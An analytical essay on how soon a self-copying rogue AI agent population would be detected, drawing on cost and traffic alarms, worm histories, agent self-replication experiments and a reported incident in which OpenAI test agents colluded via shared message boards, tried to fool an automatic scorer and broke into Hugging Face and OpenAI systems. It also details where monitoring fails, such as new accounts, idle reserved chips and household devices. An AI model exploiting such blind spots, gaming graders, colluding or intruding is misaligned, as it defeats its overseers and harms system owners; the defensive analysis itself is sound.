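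For example, if a cloud account's monthly bill has a standard deviation of $50, an alarm set at three standard deviations goes off when the bill is $150 above normal. One chip rented at $2 an hour passes that mark after 75 hours, and over a full month it adds about $1,460, or 29 standard deviations. The real cost could be higher. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, the Palisade study, puts the rent for the two H100s that its larger Qwen model needs at $5 to $8 an hour, which would add at least 73 standard deviations to the same bill.

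Suppose a provider has revenue of $500 million a day, about the size of AWS, and that this varies by 1 per cent from day to day. The standard deviation is then $5 million, and the alarm goes off at three times that, an extra $15 million. Each instance adds $48 a day, so about 310,000 instances would set it off. The account owner could notice a single instance, but growth from one instance to that number would take about 18 doublings, or 55 days at three days per doubling, before the provider's revenue analysts saw it.

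Both sets of figures are invented, but a hundredfold error in either would not close the gap between them. If the account's bill varied by $5,000 instead of $50, about ten instances on that account would still set off the alarm.

Totals are less sensitive mainly because customers' bills rise and fall together. Customers follow the same working week and respond to the same price changes, and a few are enormous. If a million accounts each varied by $50 independently, most of the variation would cancel out and the total would vary by only $50,000. About 100 extra instances would then be enough to trigger an alarm. Quarterly revenue is even less useful as an alarm, because it comes out weeks after the quarter ends.

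### What copying does to a network

An instance might attract attention before it has cost anyone much, because an agent that copies its model has to move a very large file. In Palisade's tests, the larger Qwen model's weights were about 119 gigabytes. Cybersecurity experts told Live Science that moving hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. One of them, Jeff Watkins of the consultancy NorthStar Intelligence, said that copying a full language model is nothing like copying a traditional worm, a small program that spreads between computers by itself.

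This view is surely right about an ordinary machine. Sending a 119-gigabyte file fills a one-gigabit-per-second connection for about 16 minutes. If a web server normally sends out 5 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 2 gigabytes, that transfer adds about 60 standard deviations to the day's total. Even a compressed 26-billion-parameter model, at 13 gigabytes, would add 6.5 standard deviations.

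But few web servers have the chips to run such a model. The machines most useful to a rogue agent, such as a machine-learning team's servers, are also the ones where its traffic looks most normal. Suppose one of these servers moves 500 gigabytes a day, with a standard deviation of 200. The same 119 gigabytes is then 0.6 standard deviations, too little to set off a sensible alarm.

Palisade lists other signs of a copying agent, including unusual use of AI chips, new programs serving a model and network scanning, but warns that much of this is routine wherever people work with AI. Its agents also varied in how they copied themselves, so a detection rule based on one copy might miss another.

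### How far the population gets before anyone notices

Defenders need to catch only one instance to get a first sign of trouble, and the chance of catching at least one rises quickly as the population grows.

Let T be the median time it takes for somebody to notice an instance, and assume that an instance is equally likely to be caught on any day. As in the calculation of quarterly rent, the total running time follows from the doubling time: a population that has grown from one instance to N has run for (N − 1) × D / ln 2 instance-days. Each instance-day brings a detection with probability of about ln 2 / T. Multiplying the two gives the expected number of detections so far, (N − 1) × D/T, which reaches one when

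N = 1 + T/D.

By then, there is about a 63 per cent chance that somebody has noticed at least one instance. The table gives the population's size and age at that point. The first row uses Mandiant's median for intrusions.

| Median time to notice an instance (T) | D = 1 hour | D = 3 days | D = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 241 instances, 8 hours | 4 instances, 6 days | 1 instance, 12 days |
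| 100 days | 2,401 instances, 11 hours | 34 instances, 15 days | 4 instances, 63 days |
| 1,000 days | 24,001 instances, 15 hours | 334 instances, 25 days | 34 instances, 5 months |
| 10,000 days | 240,001 instances, 18 hours | 3,334 instances, 35 days | 334 instances, 8 months |

The best argument for watching accounts is that even very inattentive defenders can notice an instance long before total compute use visibly changes. If the population doubles every three days, it reaches 1 per cent of the world's AI compute after 56 days. The first detection would take that long only if the typical instance could run unnoticed for more than 3,000 years.

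A population that doubles every hour passes 1 per cent of the world's AI compute in under 19 hours, so somebody who checks a cost report once a day may see nothing until it is too late. Only automatic alarms on networks and machines could be quick enough. A population that doubles once a month would still be tiny when somebody first noticed it, though that might be months after it started.

These are all times until someone first detects a single instance, and that person may not know that others exist.

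### Why most alarms would be false

An alarm does no good until somebody acts on it, and a provider with millions of customers gets a great many alarms.

Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, and 1,000 of them each host one rogue instance. An alarm set at three standard deviations catches all 1,000, but each month it also goes off by chance for about one in 740 of the other accounts, or about 13,500 accounts. Only 7 per cent of the alarms are real. When there were ten instances, fewer than one alarm in a thousand would have been real.

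Raising the alarm threshold would still leave the provider with many false alarms. A rogue chip adds 29 standard deviations to a small bill, so a threshold of ten would catch it, and if bills followed a bell curve, chance alone would almost never push one that high. Real bills don't follow a bell curve, because some customers start new projects and rent an AI chip for the first time, which raises their bills by just as much as a rogue chip would. If one account in a thousand does so in a given month, the provider gets 10,000 false alarms at any threshold low enough to catch a rogue instance, and real cases are still only 9 per cent of all alarms.

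Checking the alarms is feasible despite that ratio. If each alarm takes 15 minutes to check, 11,000 alarms a month would keep about 17 people busy, which a company taking in $500 million a day can afford. Asking the account's owner would cost even less, since the owner usually knows whether anyone in the company rented a chip. False alarms are much harder to deal with when there is no such owner to ask, such as when a rogue agent has opened the account itself.

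Leaving most alarms unchecked lengthens T. Checking only one in a hundred would raise the median from ten days to about 1,000. If the population doubles every three days, that delays the first detection by 19 days. This is a serious loss, but the first detection would still come a month before the population becomes visible in total compute use.

Real base rates can be far lower than one in 10,000. Reworr and Volkov (2024), in *LLM Agent Honeypot*, set up a decoy server to attract hackers and looked for AI agents among them. In about three months they recorded 8,130,731 hacking attempts and only eight potential AI agents, or about one in a million. A test that wrongly flagged one ordinary attempt in a thousand would have produced about 8,000 false alarms alongside those eight potential agents. Reworr and Volkov therefore relied on signs specific to language models, planting text that such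 a model might follow and timing the replies. The trial is about two years old, and AI agents are presumably a larger share of attackers today.

Further investigation removes most of the errors. Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, checked 253 public reports of harmful incidents involving AI agents against the most detailed sources available. They corrected 76 records, usually a number, a date or a model's name, but only two contradicted their sources. In one, a headline blamed an AI agent for deleting a finished season of a Swedish television show, but the broadcaster investigated and blamed human error. A case is usually real by the time it reaches the public, but a fast-growing population may have doubled many times by then.

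### What has exposed unauthorised computing so far

With no rogue population on record, the evidence comes from other people and programs that used computing power without permission.

Stolen access to AI models is the clearest example of a bill exposing an intruder. Google's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026), written with Mandiant, describes criminals who take over a company's access to a model and leave the company to pay. The Hacker News' *Google Warns LLMjacking Attacks Are Costing Some Enterprises Up to $1 Million* (2026) reports that charges passed $100,000 in a single day in some incidents, and reached $1 million at some organisations before anyone cut off the access. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) adds that the findings come from incident response work across several cloud and model providers.

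Renting about 2,100 H100s, the size of a population after 11 doublings, costs about $100,000 a day. Losing that much would be a disaster for most customers, but it is only a fiftieth of one standard deviation in daily revenue for the provider that takes in $500 million a day.

The signal was large, but the delay is less encouraging. Running up $1 million takes ten days at $100,000 a day, and longer at a slower rate, so the charges must have been far outside the normal range for days before somebody stopped them. Ten days is also Mandiant's median for intrusions in general. The match may be a coincidence, but it suggests that a huge bill doesn't guarantee a quick response.

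Cryptocurrency mining in hijacked cloud accounts is a closer parallel to a rogue population in one respect, because the intruder wants the computing power itself. The signs are heavy processor use and a rising bill. Google and Mandiant contrast the sudden charges from stolen model access with the gradual consumption typical of mining, so a miner may take longer to stand out. Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say* reports one case of how far such software can spread. Growing from one server to 3,400 takes nearly 12 doublings. The same number of rogue instances, each using one H100, would use less than 0.01 per cent of the world's AI compute.

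Firewall alerts exposed an AI agent in training at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, whose researchers described the episode in their report on a model called ROME. Live Science reports that the agent had broken out of its test environment and mined cryptocurrency without permission. The researchers do not appear to have published how long this lasted or what it cost. In July 2026, unusual data transfers likewise alerted the UK's AI Security Institute to unauthorised activity by its own agents. In both cases, the people who launched the agents also ran the network and had good reason to watch it. That will not be true of most machines a rogue agent might reach.

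The agent reported in October 2026 was discovered through a decoy. The security company Symantec had put a fake AI service online that appeared unprotected, and in the summer an attack tool tried to use it. *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* (Markovic, 2026) describes the tool as an AI agent that looks for models left open on the internet and uses them to plan further break-ins, for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. Its operators had sent the decoy their complete instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

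The owner of a recruited model loses processing time or pays fees for its use. The total loss to victims is unknown. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Symantec published its findings on 21 October. Even if the capture came at the end of August, 51 days passed before the public heard of it, long enough for 17 doublings at three days each. Symantec may well have warned people privately much sooner. The case is also quite different from a rogue population, because attackers built the agent and gave it its goals. The decoy did not run the agent's tools, so the episode shows what the agent was meant to do but not how well it worked.

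The security company Zenity also recorded three separate operators using its decoy AI servers to run their own agents between March and May 2026.

A decoy has an unusually good baseline because it has no legitimate users, so every request to it is at least a little suspicious. But decoys can receive so many requests that an unfamiliar agent could easily go unrecognised among them. Symantec's decoy logged more than 127,000, from tens of thousands of addresses. Kaspersky's *LLM raiders and how to repel them* describes another that a public scanning service found within three hours of its launch. It received over 113,000 requests in the following month, 23 per cent of them aimed at AI systems. Techzine describes a campaign in which decoys recorded 35,000 attack sessions against AI infrastructure around the turn of 2026, an average of 972 a day.

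Still, even a few decoys could help a lot against a population that spreads by trying exposed servers one after another. The security company Sysdig cites a count of roughly 175,000 publicly exposed servers running Ollama, a program for using AI models on one's own hardware. If 100 of these are decoys and each rogue instance tries 29 servers a day at random, an instance typically takes 42 days to reach a decoy. With D at three days, the formula gives a first contact at about 15 instances, 12 days after the start. However, a population that rents its chips has no reason to contact a decoy.

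Companies that serve models can also look at what an account asks for as well as what it spends. Anthropic banned 832 accounts for cyber-related misuse between March 2025 and March 2026, or roughly 16 a week, after finding them through automated safeguards and its own investigations. This works only while an agent uses the company's model, because the company can't see requests to a downloaded model that the agent runs on its own hardware.

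Sometimes people discover agents through what they post online. In September 2026, Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* described how thousands of agents, believed to be OpenAI's, had used an abandoned German wiki as a message board to trade answers on a timed test. After Reuters reported on the wiki, volunteers kept finding other sites where agents had gathered. Anyone could read the agents' posts, although a few thousand agents would use too little compute to be noticeable in world totals.

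None of these cases was discovered through a measure of total compute use. This is good evidence about which signals work, but not about how often they work, because the record includes only intrusions that someone noticed. It probably omits the miners and thieves who used computing power most discreetly.

### Where nobody is looking

Critics of this view can accept all of those cases and still object that many instances would not cause a deviation from any baseline that someone monitors.

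A newly rented account has no history, so the provider can compare it only with other new accounts, whose spending varies widely. If new customers spend $500 in their first month on average, with a standard deviation of $2,000, an instance costing $1,460 is about half a standard deviation above the mean. The figure of 29 standard deviations applied to an established account that somebody had taken over. Downloading a model and running it on a rented chip is also no longer unusual for a new customer, since providers rent out the chips for that purpose.

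Some established accounts would not show a higher bill. If an instance runs on a reserved chip that would otherwise be idle, for example, the customer pays nothing extra. Someone would notice the instance only by checking the chip's activity or by finding the chip occupied when they wanted to use it.

On privately owned machines, only the electricity bill rises. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, or about 511 kilowatt-hours a month. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, that adds $77, which is 1.5 standard deviations if the electricity bill also varies by $50, and would not trigger the owner's alarm. The 175,000 exposed servers that Sysdig mentions also suggest that some owners would miss the increase, since people who leave a server open to the internet are unlikely to be studying its power use.

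However, these gaps would have to cover almost the whole population to protect it. Suppose 99 per cent of instances run where nobody ever looks, and the remaining 1 per cent run where the median time to notice them is ten days. T is then about 1,000 days when averaged over the population. If the population doubles every three days, somebody notices the first instance after 25 days, when there are about 334. The objection is therefore right about most individual instances, but somebody would probably still notice the population long before it reached 1 per cent of the world's AI compute.

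The calculation assumes that the population spreads across both monitored and unmonitored machines. It fails if every instance runs on unmonitored ones. Household devices are probably the most worrying example, because they belong to millions of people who have no security staff and no cloud bill. A population confined to them could grow very large without triggering an account alarm or showing up in world compute use.

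## The first dispute: how long fast doubling lasts outside a laboratory

The dispute is over whether the tenth and fifteenth doublings would be as quick as the first. Both sides largely agree that an agent with a suitable machine within reach can install its first copy there in about an hour, as Palisade measured. One instance needs 18.6 doublings to become 400,000, which would use 1 per cent of the world's AI compute, and the laboratory experiments with self-copying agents have covered fewer than five.

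Even a small, steady slowdown can add weeks or months. Suppose the first doubling takes a day and each later one takes 10 per cent longer than the one before. The population then reaches 400,000 after 49 days instead of 19. If each doubling takes 20 per cent longer, it needs 144 days. The slow view is harder to defend if the first doubling takes only an hour. The total would then reach three months only if each doubling took about 45 per cent longer than the last, with the nineteenth taking over a month.

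Nobody has watched agents double that many times, but worms have done it on the real internet, and researchers measured their growth.

### Code Red, 2001

On 19 July 2001 the Code Red worm infected 359,104 computers in less than 14 hours, which is 18.5 doublings from a single machine. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and Brown tracked it by recording the traffic that infected machines sent to monitored blocks of internet addresses. Growth was exponential from 11:00 to 16:30. Their fitted curve rises from about 120 machines at 11:00 to 180,000 at 16:00. That is 10.5 doublings in five hours, and growth hardly slowed until the last one.

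Code Red's doubling time is usually given as 37 minutes, but that seems to be the time each infected machine initially took to find one new machine to infect. In the fitted curve, each infected machine at first finds 1.6 new ones per hour, or one every 37.5 minutes. Because the new machines start searching immediately, the population doubles in ln 2 / 1.6 hours, or 26 minutes. At that rate, 18.5 doublings take 8 hours, compared with 11 hours if the doubling time were 37 minutes.

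Code Red slowed because it was running out of vulnerable machines to infect. In *How to Own the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver (2002) fitted a similar curve, in which each infected machine initially infected 1.8 others per hour. They concluded that the worm had infected nearly all the vulnerable machines a few hours before midnight, when a limit in its code stopped it from spreading.

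A version released a week earlier had stayed small because all its copies tried the same addresses in the same order. Additional copies found almost nothing new, so growth was linear. A rogue population's growth could slow for a similar reason if its instances all ran the same model and tended to choose the same targets.

The worm started spreading again on 1 August. Staniford and colleagues' fit gives 0.7 new infections per hour for each infected machine, so the doubling time had risen from 23 minutes to about an hour. They inferred that owners had fixed slightly more than half of the vulnerable machines, but Moore and colleagues, who tested a sample of the original victims every day, found that only about 32 per cent had been patched before the second outbreak. The worm still reached about 275,000 addresses by midnight.

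For a worm that searches at random, fixing half of the vulnerable machines doubles the doubling time and halves the number of machines it can infect. When the doubling time is under half an hour, this delays saturation only by hours.

### Slammer, 2003

The Slammer worm infected at least 75,000 machines on 25 January 2003, or 16.2 doublings from a single machine. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives its doubling time in the first minute as 8.5 seconds, give or take a second. That figure comes from a rate of seven new infections per minute for each infected machine. Because newly infected machines also spread the worm, the strict doubling time is ln 2 divided by that rate, or about six seconds.

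Even at 8.5 seconds each, 16.2 doublings take only 2 minutes 18 seconds. Slammer needed up to ten minutes to infect 90 per cent of the vulnerable machines because its copies were competing for network capacity. Their combined rate peaked at 55 million probes per second after about three minutes. An average copy sent about 4,000 probes per second in the early phase, and at that rate about 14,000 machines would have been enough to reach the peak. The fast phase therefore ended, in effect, after nearly 14 doublings, while many vulnerable machines were still uninfected.

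Defenders did little to slow Slammer's spread. Many sites blocked its traffic within an hour, but by then the worm had infected nearly every machine it could. Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw it exploited the previous summer.

### Mirai, 2016

Mirai spread among home routers, security cameras and video recorders. *Understanding the Mirai Botnet*, by Antonakakis, April and colleagues, reports 834 infected devices after one minute, 11,000 after ten minutes and 64,500 after 20 hours. It gives an initial doubling time of 75 minutes, which equals 20 hours divided by the 16 doublings needed to reach about 64,500 devices from one.

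Growth slowed sharply as the population rose. Going from 834 devices to 11,000 took nine minutes, or 2.4 minutes per doubling. Going from 11,000 to 64,500 took nearly 20 hours, or almost eight hours per doubling. About two more doublings, to a plateau of 200,000 to 300,000, took until September, a month or more after the start. At the early rate, the population would have grown from 11,000 to 300,000 within 12 minutes.

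The program probably wasn't spreading itself during the very fast start. A single computer had scanned the internet for about two hours earlier that night, so whoever ran it presumably already had a list of vulnerable devices. Antonakakis and colleagues suggest that growth was slower afterwards because of weak devices, inefficient password guessing or a bottleneck in the central system that installed the program.

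In late November, a variant of Mirai began to exploit a different weakness, in home routers. The population rose to 600,000 but soon fell, probably because Deutsche Telekom had patched its customers' routers. By the end of February 2017 it was about 100,000. Three networks accounted for about 30 per cent of the long decline. One of them, Telefónica Colombia, had hosted the most infected devices and lost 98.5 per cent of them, so some network operators had probably taken action.

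| Worm | Usual doubling time | Machines | Doublings from one machine | What ended the fast growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 37 minutes (strictly 26) | 359,000 | 18.5 | Few vulnerable machines left |
| Slammer | 8.5 seconds (strictly 6) | at least 75,000 | 16.2 | Network capacity, from about 14 doublings |
| Mirai | 75 minutes (an average) | 200,000 to 300,000 | about 18 | Unclear, from about 13 doublings |

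This table has evidence for both sides. Code Red kept up its early pace almost to the end, and nobody stopped it in time, which is consistent with the fast view. But Slammer and Mirai both slowed sharply at between 10,000 and 15,000 machines. A rogue population of 14,000 instances, at one H100-equivalent each, would use only 0.035 per cent of the world's AI compute. If its growth slowed at that point, it would still need nearly five doublings to reach 1 per cent, and those could take up most of the total time to that level.

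### How agents differ from worms

An agent is much larger than any of these worms. *Inside the Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives Slammer's size as 376 bytes, or 404 with addressing information, and Code Red's as about 4 kilobytes. The weights of the larger Qwen model in Palisade's tests take up 119 gigabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, Slammer could send a copy of itself in about 30 microseconds, while the Qwen weights would take 2.6 hours. Such an agent population therefore could not double in seconds, but it might double within a few hours.

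Agents also make far fewer attempts than Slammer did. At 4,000 probes per second and seven new victims per minute, Slammer sent about 34,000 probes for every machine it infected. An agent making 29 attempts a day, the rate implied by Palisade's timings, would need more than three years to make that many. A real agent wouldn't be that slow, because it could leave much of the searching to ordinary software. But Palisade's timings don't include any searching, because the prompt named the target. The search could easily become the slowest part once the nearest suitable machines are taken.

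For world compute use, the most important difference between these worms and an AI agent is the hardware they need. Slammer and Code Red could run on practically any machine with the right flaw, and Mirai ran on cameras. An agent needs a machine that can run its model, or access to one. If 300,000 household devices, as many as Mirai had at the top of its plateau, resembled the TV boxes in Zhou and Freeman's tests, they would together have only about as much computing power as six H100s.

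Agents have the advantage of being able to change their methods. A single patch protects a machine from Code Red for good, but an agent blocked by a patch can look for another weakness. The nearest thing to a precedent is Mirai's router variant, whose new method roughly doubled the botnet, but only briefly. However, people had to write that variant, and an agent might find new methods much more often.

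### The Toronto experiment

The best test of this ability is the worm experiment by Guan and colleagues, at the University of Toronto and elsewhere. Their 33 machines included Linux and Windows servers, workstations and simulated household devices, and their weaknesses differed widely. A conventional worm with one fixed method would have taken over only the few machines that had the flaw it exploited.

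On average, the agents correctly identified a weakness on 31.3 of the 33 machines and gained full control of 23.1 (70 per cent of the network), and 20.4 (62 per cent) ended up running copies. The paper gives the share under full control as 73.8 per cent, but that is a share of the 31.3 machines. The copies went through about five generations on average and seven at most.

Three of the machines had flaws that became public only in April and May 2026, after the model's training data ended. The researchers gave the agents published information about these flaws, and the agents gained full control in 41 of 67 attempts (61 per cent), compared with 44 per cent of all attempts. The ceiling on an agent population can therefore rise whenever somebody publishes a new flaw and fall again as owners install the patch, whereas Code Red's ceiling was fixed.

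The growth curve gives less support to the fast view, because the number of copies at first rose roughly in a straight line. If every copy can make more copies, growth would be expected to speed up as the population grows. It may not have done so because the experiment's computing power was fixed. All 15 runs took place at the same time and shared 30 AI chips, which let each run make about ten requests to the model at once, however many agents it had.

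Guan and colleagues acknowledge that the shared chips may have sped up the early spread. The shared chips may also have slowed the later stages, because capturing more machines gave the population no extra computing power. The estimated early doubling time of about a day could therefore be too short or too long.

In a real outbreak, the population would have to do its reasoning on compromised chips. The design allows for this because a copy on a machine with a suitable chip runs the model there and answers requests from copies on weaker machines. In the separate test with real chips, where the agent had administrator access from the start, it launched a copy in 30 of 32 attempts, but only 22 of those copies had their own working model. If that lower rate applied to every new copy, the doubling time would be only about a quarter longer.

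The scarcity of chips matters much more. If we count only instances on machines with their own chip, the population in this network could not exceed five, which is 2.3 doublings from one. The experiment is therefore strong evidence that agents can adapt to unfamiliar machines, but it provides almost no evidence about whether fast doubling would last through the tenth doubling.

The network was also undefended, and every machine could reach every other, a layout that Guan and colleagues describe as a worst case for the defender.

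### Evidence that would favour each side

For now, the slow view looks stronger for data centre chips. The worms grew until they ran short of machines or network capacity, and a population that needs AI chips would probably run short of them much sooner. The fast view is more plausible for household devices, where a rapidly growing population would barely affect world compute use.

A count of the AI chips that an intruder could reach would do most to settle this dispute. Guan and colleagues estimate that Nvidia shipped 15 to 20 million data centre chips over four years, most of them with enough memory to run their model, but that figure includes chips an intruder couldn't reach. A population that lives entirely on compromised chips can't use 1 per cent of the world's AI compute unless an intruder can reach at least 1 per cent of it. If the five largest owners kept their chips secure, the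 population would need about one in 29 of everybody else's to reach that level.

If a survey found only a few thousand reachable chips, growth on stolen hardware would end after about 12 doublings. The population would then have to pay for more chips, and its income would limit how fast it grew. If the survey found several hundred thousand, the view that fast doubling lasts would be much more credible.

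Success rates against defended systems matter almost as much. In the Toronto experiment, about 39 per cent of attempts produced a working copy, and the doubling time of a day implies that each attempt took about 11 hours. If defences cut the success rate to a tenth of that, the doubling time would rise to nearly nine days, and the population would need more than five months to reach 400,000. To reach that size within a month, the agents would have to succeed in at least 23 per cent of their attempts on real, defended machines. Quicker attempts would considerably lower the required success rate. If each attempt took 50 minutes, even 6 per cent, Palisade's weakest result, would be enough.

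The evidence on defended systems is mixed. Guan and colleagues cite a 2025 assessment by Chen and colleagues in which none of 17 models completed an attack against state-of-the-art defences. They also cite a 2026 study by Lin and colleagues in which an agent did better than nine out of ten professional security testers on a live enterprise network. That agent used large commercial models and did not copy itself, so the study shows that agents can get into real networks but not that a population could spread through them. Today's models are stronger than those in the 2025 assessment, which somewhat supports the fast view.

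A larger contained experiment could directly measure whether the doubling time stays constant. On a network of 1,000 machines, a population could double nearly ten times. If each doubling took 20 per cent longer than the one before, the tenth would take five times as long as the first, which would be easy to detect. With only the four or so doublings in the Toronto network, the last would take less than twice as long as the first, and variation between runs could easily hide the difference. Each captured chip would have to do its own share of the reasoning, or the experiment would have the same problem with a fixed supply of computing power.

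The researchers could also fix some of the weaknesses partway through. Code Red's doubling time more than doubled between July and August 2001, while owners were patching their machines. If similar repairs slowed agents as much, their ability to adapt would make little practical difference. If the agents' doubling time hardly changed, the worms' ceilings would be a poor guide to how far agents could spread.

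## The second dispute: how soon one detected instance is recognised as one of many

A company that finds a rogue instance on one of its servers will probably treat it as an ordinary break-in, wipe the server, change the passwords and close the case. The rest of the population keeps doubling. Early detection does little good unless someone links that instance to others before the population doubles several more times, and it is hard to say how long that would take.

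People who trust alarms on single accounts can argue that a population doubling every three days is still tiny when somebody first notices an instance, so investigators have weeks to work out what they have found. Sceptics can reply that the evidence would be spread across many companies' records, and each company would have little reason to think the others have the same problem.

The recognition lag, L, is the time between the first detection and the moment when somebody realises that the instance belongs to a growing population. By then the population has grown to

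N at recognition = N at first detection × 2^(L/D).

During a ten-day lag, a population that doubles every 30 days grows only 1.26-fold. One that doubles every three days grows tenfold, and one that doubles every day grows 1,024-fold. At one doubling an hour, the formula gives a 73-digit number, far more than the number of machines on Earth, so the population would run out of machines long before anybody recognised it.

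Waiting until the population shows up in world compute totals would leave little time to react. Growing from 1 per cent of the world's AI compute to all of it takes about 6.6 doublings (log2 of 100). That is less than seven hours at an hour per doubling, 20 days at three days per doubling, and six and a half months at a month per doubling. Growth would slow over the last few doublings as the population neared the limit, but quarterly revenue figures would still come too late for anything that doubles every three days.

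### How long intruders go unnoticed

The ten-day median that Palisade cites comes from the 2024 edition of Mandiant's yearly report on the intrusions it investigates. Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*, gives a median of 14 days for 2025, up from 11 the year before. Mandiant (2026) attributes the rise to intruders who stay hidden for longer, often on network-edge devices that lack standard monitoring. The median is still far below the 146 days that Briefly's news digest, *M-Trends 2026* (2026), gives for 2015.

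The spread around the median is wide. For espionage, and for North Korean IT workers who get themselves hired by foreign companies, the median was 122 days. A rogue agent that rents its chips and pays its bills may be more like those intruders than like a criminal who reveals himself by demanding a ransom.

These are all times until somebody detects an intruder, not until somebody recognises a group. They determine how large the population is when the recognition lag begins. The table uses the 14-day median and the earlier formula for the first detection, 1 + T/D. The last column shows how long the lag could be before the population reached 400,000 instances, which would use 1 per cent of the world's AI compute.

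| Doubling time | Instances at first detection | Instances after a ten-day lag | Longest lag before 1% of world compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 337 | no machines left | 10 hours |
| 1 day | 15 | 15,400 | 15 days |
| 3 days | 6 | 57 | 48 days |
| 30 days | 1 or 2 | 2 | 18 months |

Slower detection would use up only part of this time. If the median time to detect an instance were 122 days and the population doubled every three days, the first detection would come after 16 days, at about 42 instances, and investigators would still have 40 days. A median of 1,000 days would leave them 31 days, and could result if hardly anybody were watching.

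How soon one instance is linked to others also depends on who finds the intruder. Kutscher reports that organisations found the first evidence themselves in 52 per cent of cases, up from 43 per cent in 2024, and Briefly reports that 34 per cent of victims heard from an outside party. The rest presumably heard from the intruders. An outside party may take longer to notice an intrusion because it can't see inside the victim's network. But it often learns of one victim while investigating another, in which case the two are already linked when it gives the warning.

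Old records may be gone by the time anyone looks for a link. Kutscher notes that organisations commonly keep logs for 90 days, while some intruders have stayed for nearly 400. A population that doubled every three days would grow from one instance to 16 million in 72 days, so 90 days of logs would cover its entire history. If it doubled once a month, the logs would cover only the last three doublings, and the records of the first instances would be gone.

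### The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident

The closest documented case of many agents acting together happened in July 2026. OpenAI was testing two models on ExploitGym, a set of tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. Some tasks were accidentally impossible, and agents stuck on them looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but they discovered they could leave one another messages in a shared store of software packages.

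*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board and more than 70,000 messages and files. The three investigators, from METR and Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. About 700 of the agents had joined the attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and data. Most were trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

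More than 50 agents found the board within a few hours of the first message on 8 July, which is 5.6 doublings from a single agent. The next 4.6 doublings, from 50 to 1,200, took about five days.

However, OpenAI had launched all the agents itself, in batches. Recruitment enlarged the group without adding to the number of agents running, so the population was not self-sustaining. A large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish, and the attack subsided. The incident therefore does not show how fast a rogue population would double, but it is a good test of how quickly people can tell that many agents are involved.

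Hugging Face was fairly quick to notice. According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents first extracted confidential data from Hugging Face's systems early on 11 July. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) dates the last recorded action to the afternoon of 13 July, after the company's security team had cut off network access. The interval was less than two and a half days, compared with a median of 14 days.

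Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, says that an AI system for sorting security alerts exposed the break-in by connecting several signals. noze reports that several layers of the company's defences had already raised alerts during the attack, but nobody had given them a high enough priority or put them together.

Hugging Face could tell that it was dealing with AI. It described an autonomous agent system working through "a swarm of short-lived sandboxes", the isolated environments in which agents run code. But it did not know which model was behind the attack or who was running it. Its disclosure gives no number of agents, and the 700 involved looked like one campaign from outside.

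OpenAI took longer, even though the agents were its own. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, writes that the company did not know about the breach until a week afterwards. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the break-in had affected its data. Two days later a monitoring tool detected unusual activity involving accounts and access rights on OpenAI's internal systems. The alert had nothing to do with Hugging Face. Agents were by then breaking into OpenAI's own infrastructure, and the company might have taken even longer if they hadn't been.

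Staff began stopping the tests less than six hours after that alert. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials because of the break-in. Hugging Face had also found the address of an OpenAI server and the same outside storage account. The two investigations were combined because of these three matches.

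### When the lag began

The recognition lag in this case depends on which sign counts as the first detection. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several earlier signs, including an agent that a team at OpenAI saw using a message board in late May and a security tool's report on 27 June of agents scanning the internal network. The table gives the number of days from each sign to 20 July and how much a doubling population would have grown in that time.

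| First sign | Days until 20 July | Growth at D = 1 day | Growth at D = 3 days | Growth at D = 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A team sees an agent on a message board, about 26 May | 55 | no machines left | 330,000-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Alert about network scanning, 27 June | 23 | 8.4 million-fold | 203-fold | 1.7-fold |
| Hugging Face cuts off the intruder, 13 July | 7 | 128-fold | 5-fold | 1.2-fold |
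| Alert about accounts and access rights, 19 July | 1 | 2-fold | 1.3-fold | 1.02-fold |

The first two rows are somewhat unfair to OpenAI, because those signs came from test and training runs before the July agents had started. But the behaviour was the same, and some of the July agents ran on a model that had learned from it in training.

In the most instructive case, the alert of 27 June, the staff who investigated worked out that agents were using a message board and traced the activity to ExploitGym. So they recognised a group, apparently without much delay, and then advised that there was no need to stop the test. On 5 July, after the agents had overloaded and crashed the package store, a second investigation found that they had gained administrator access to it. OpenAI took the store offline and repaired it, and the tests resumed on 7 July. According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible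 for incident response did not at that time appreciate the message board or why it mattered.

The formula treats recognition as a single moment, but in a large organisation it seems to have at least two parts. Somebody has to see that there are many agents, and somebody with the authority to act has to believe this is serious. At OpenAI the first part took very little time in June, and the second took more than three weeks.

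Whether the same delays would have been too long with a real population depends on how fast it doubled. At three days per doubling, six instances would have grown to about 1,200 during a 23-day lag, and even the 55-day lag would have only slightly exceeded the 48 days available. At one doubling a day, a 23-day lag would have been too long, but a seven-day lag would have been acceptable. At one doubling an hour, all four delays would have been too long.

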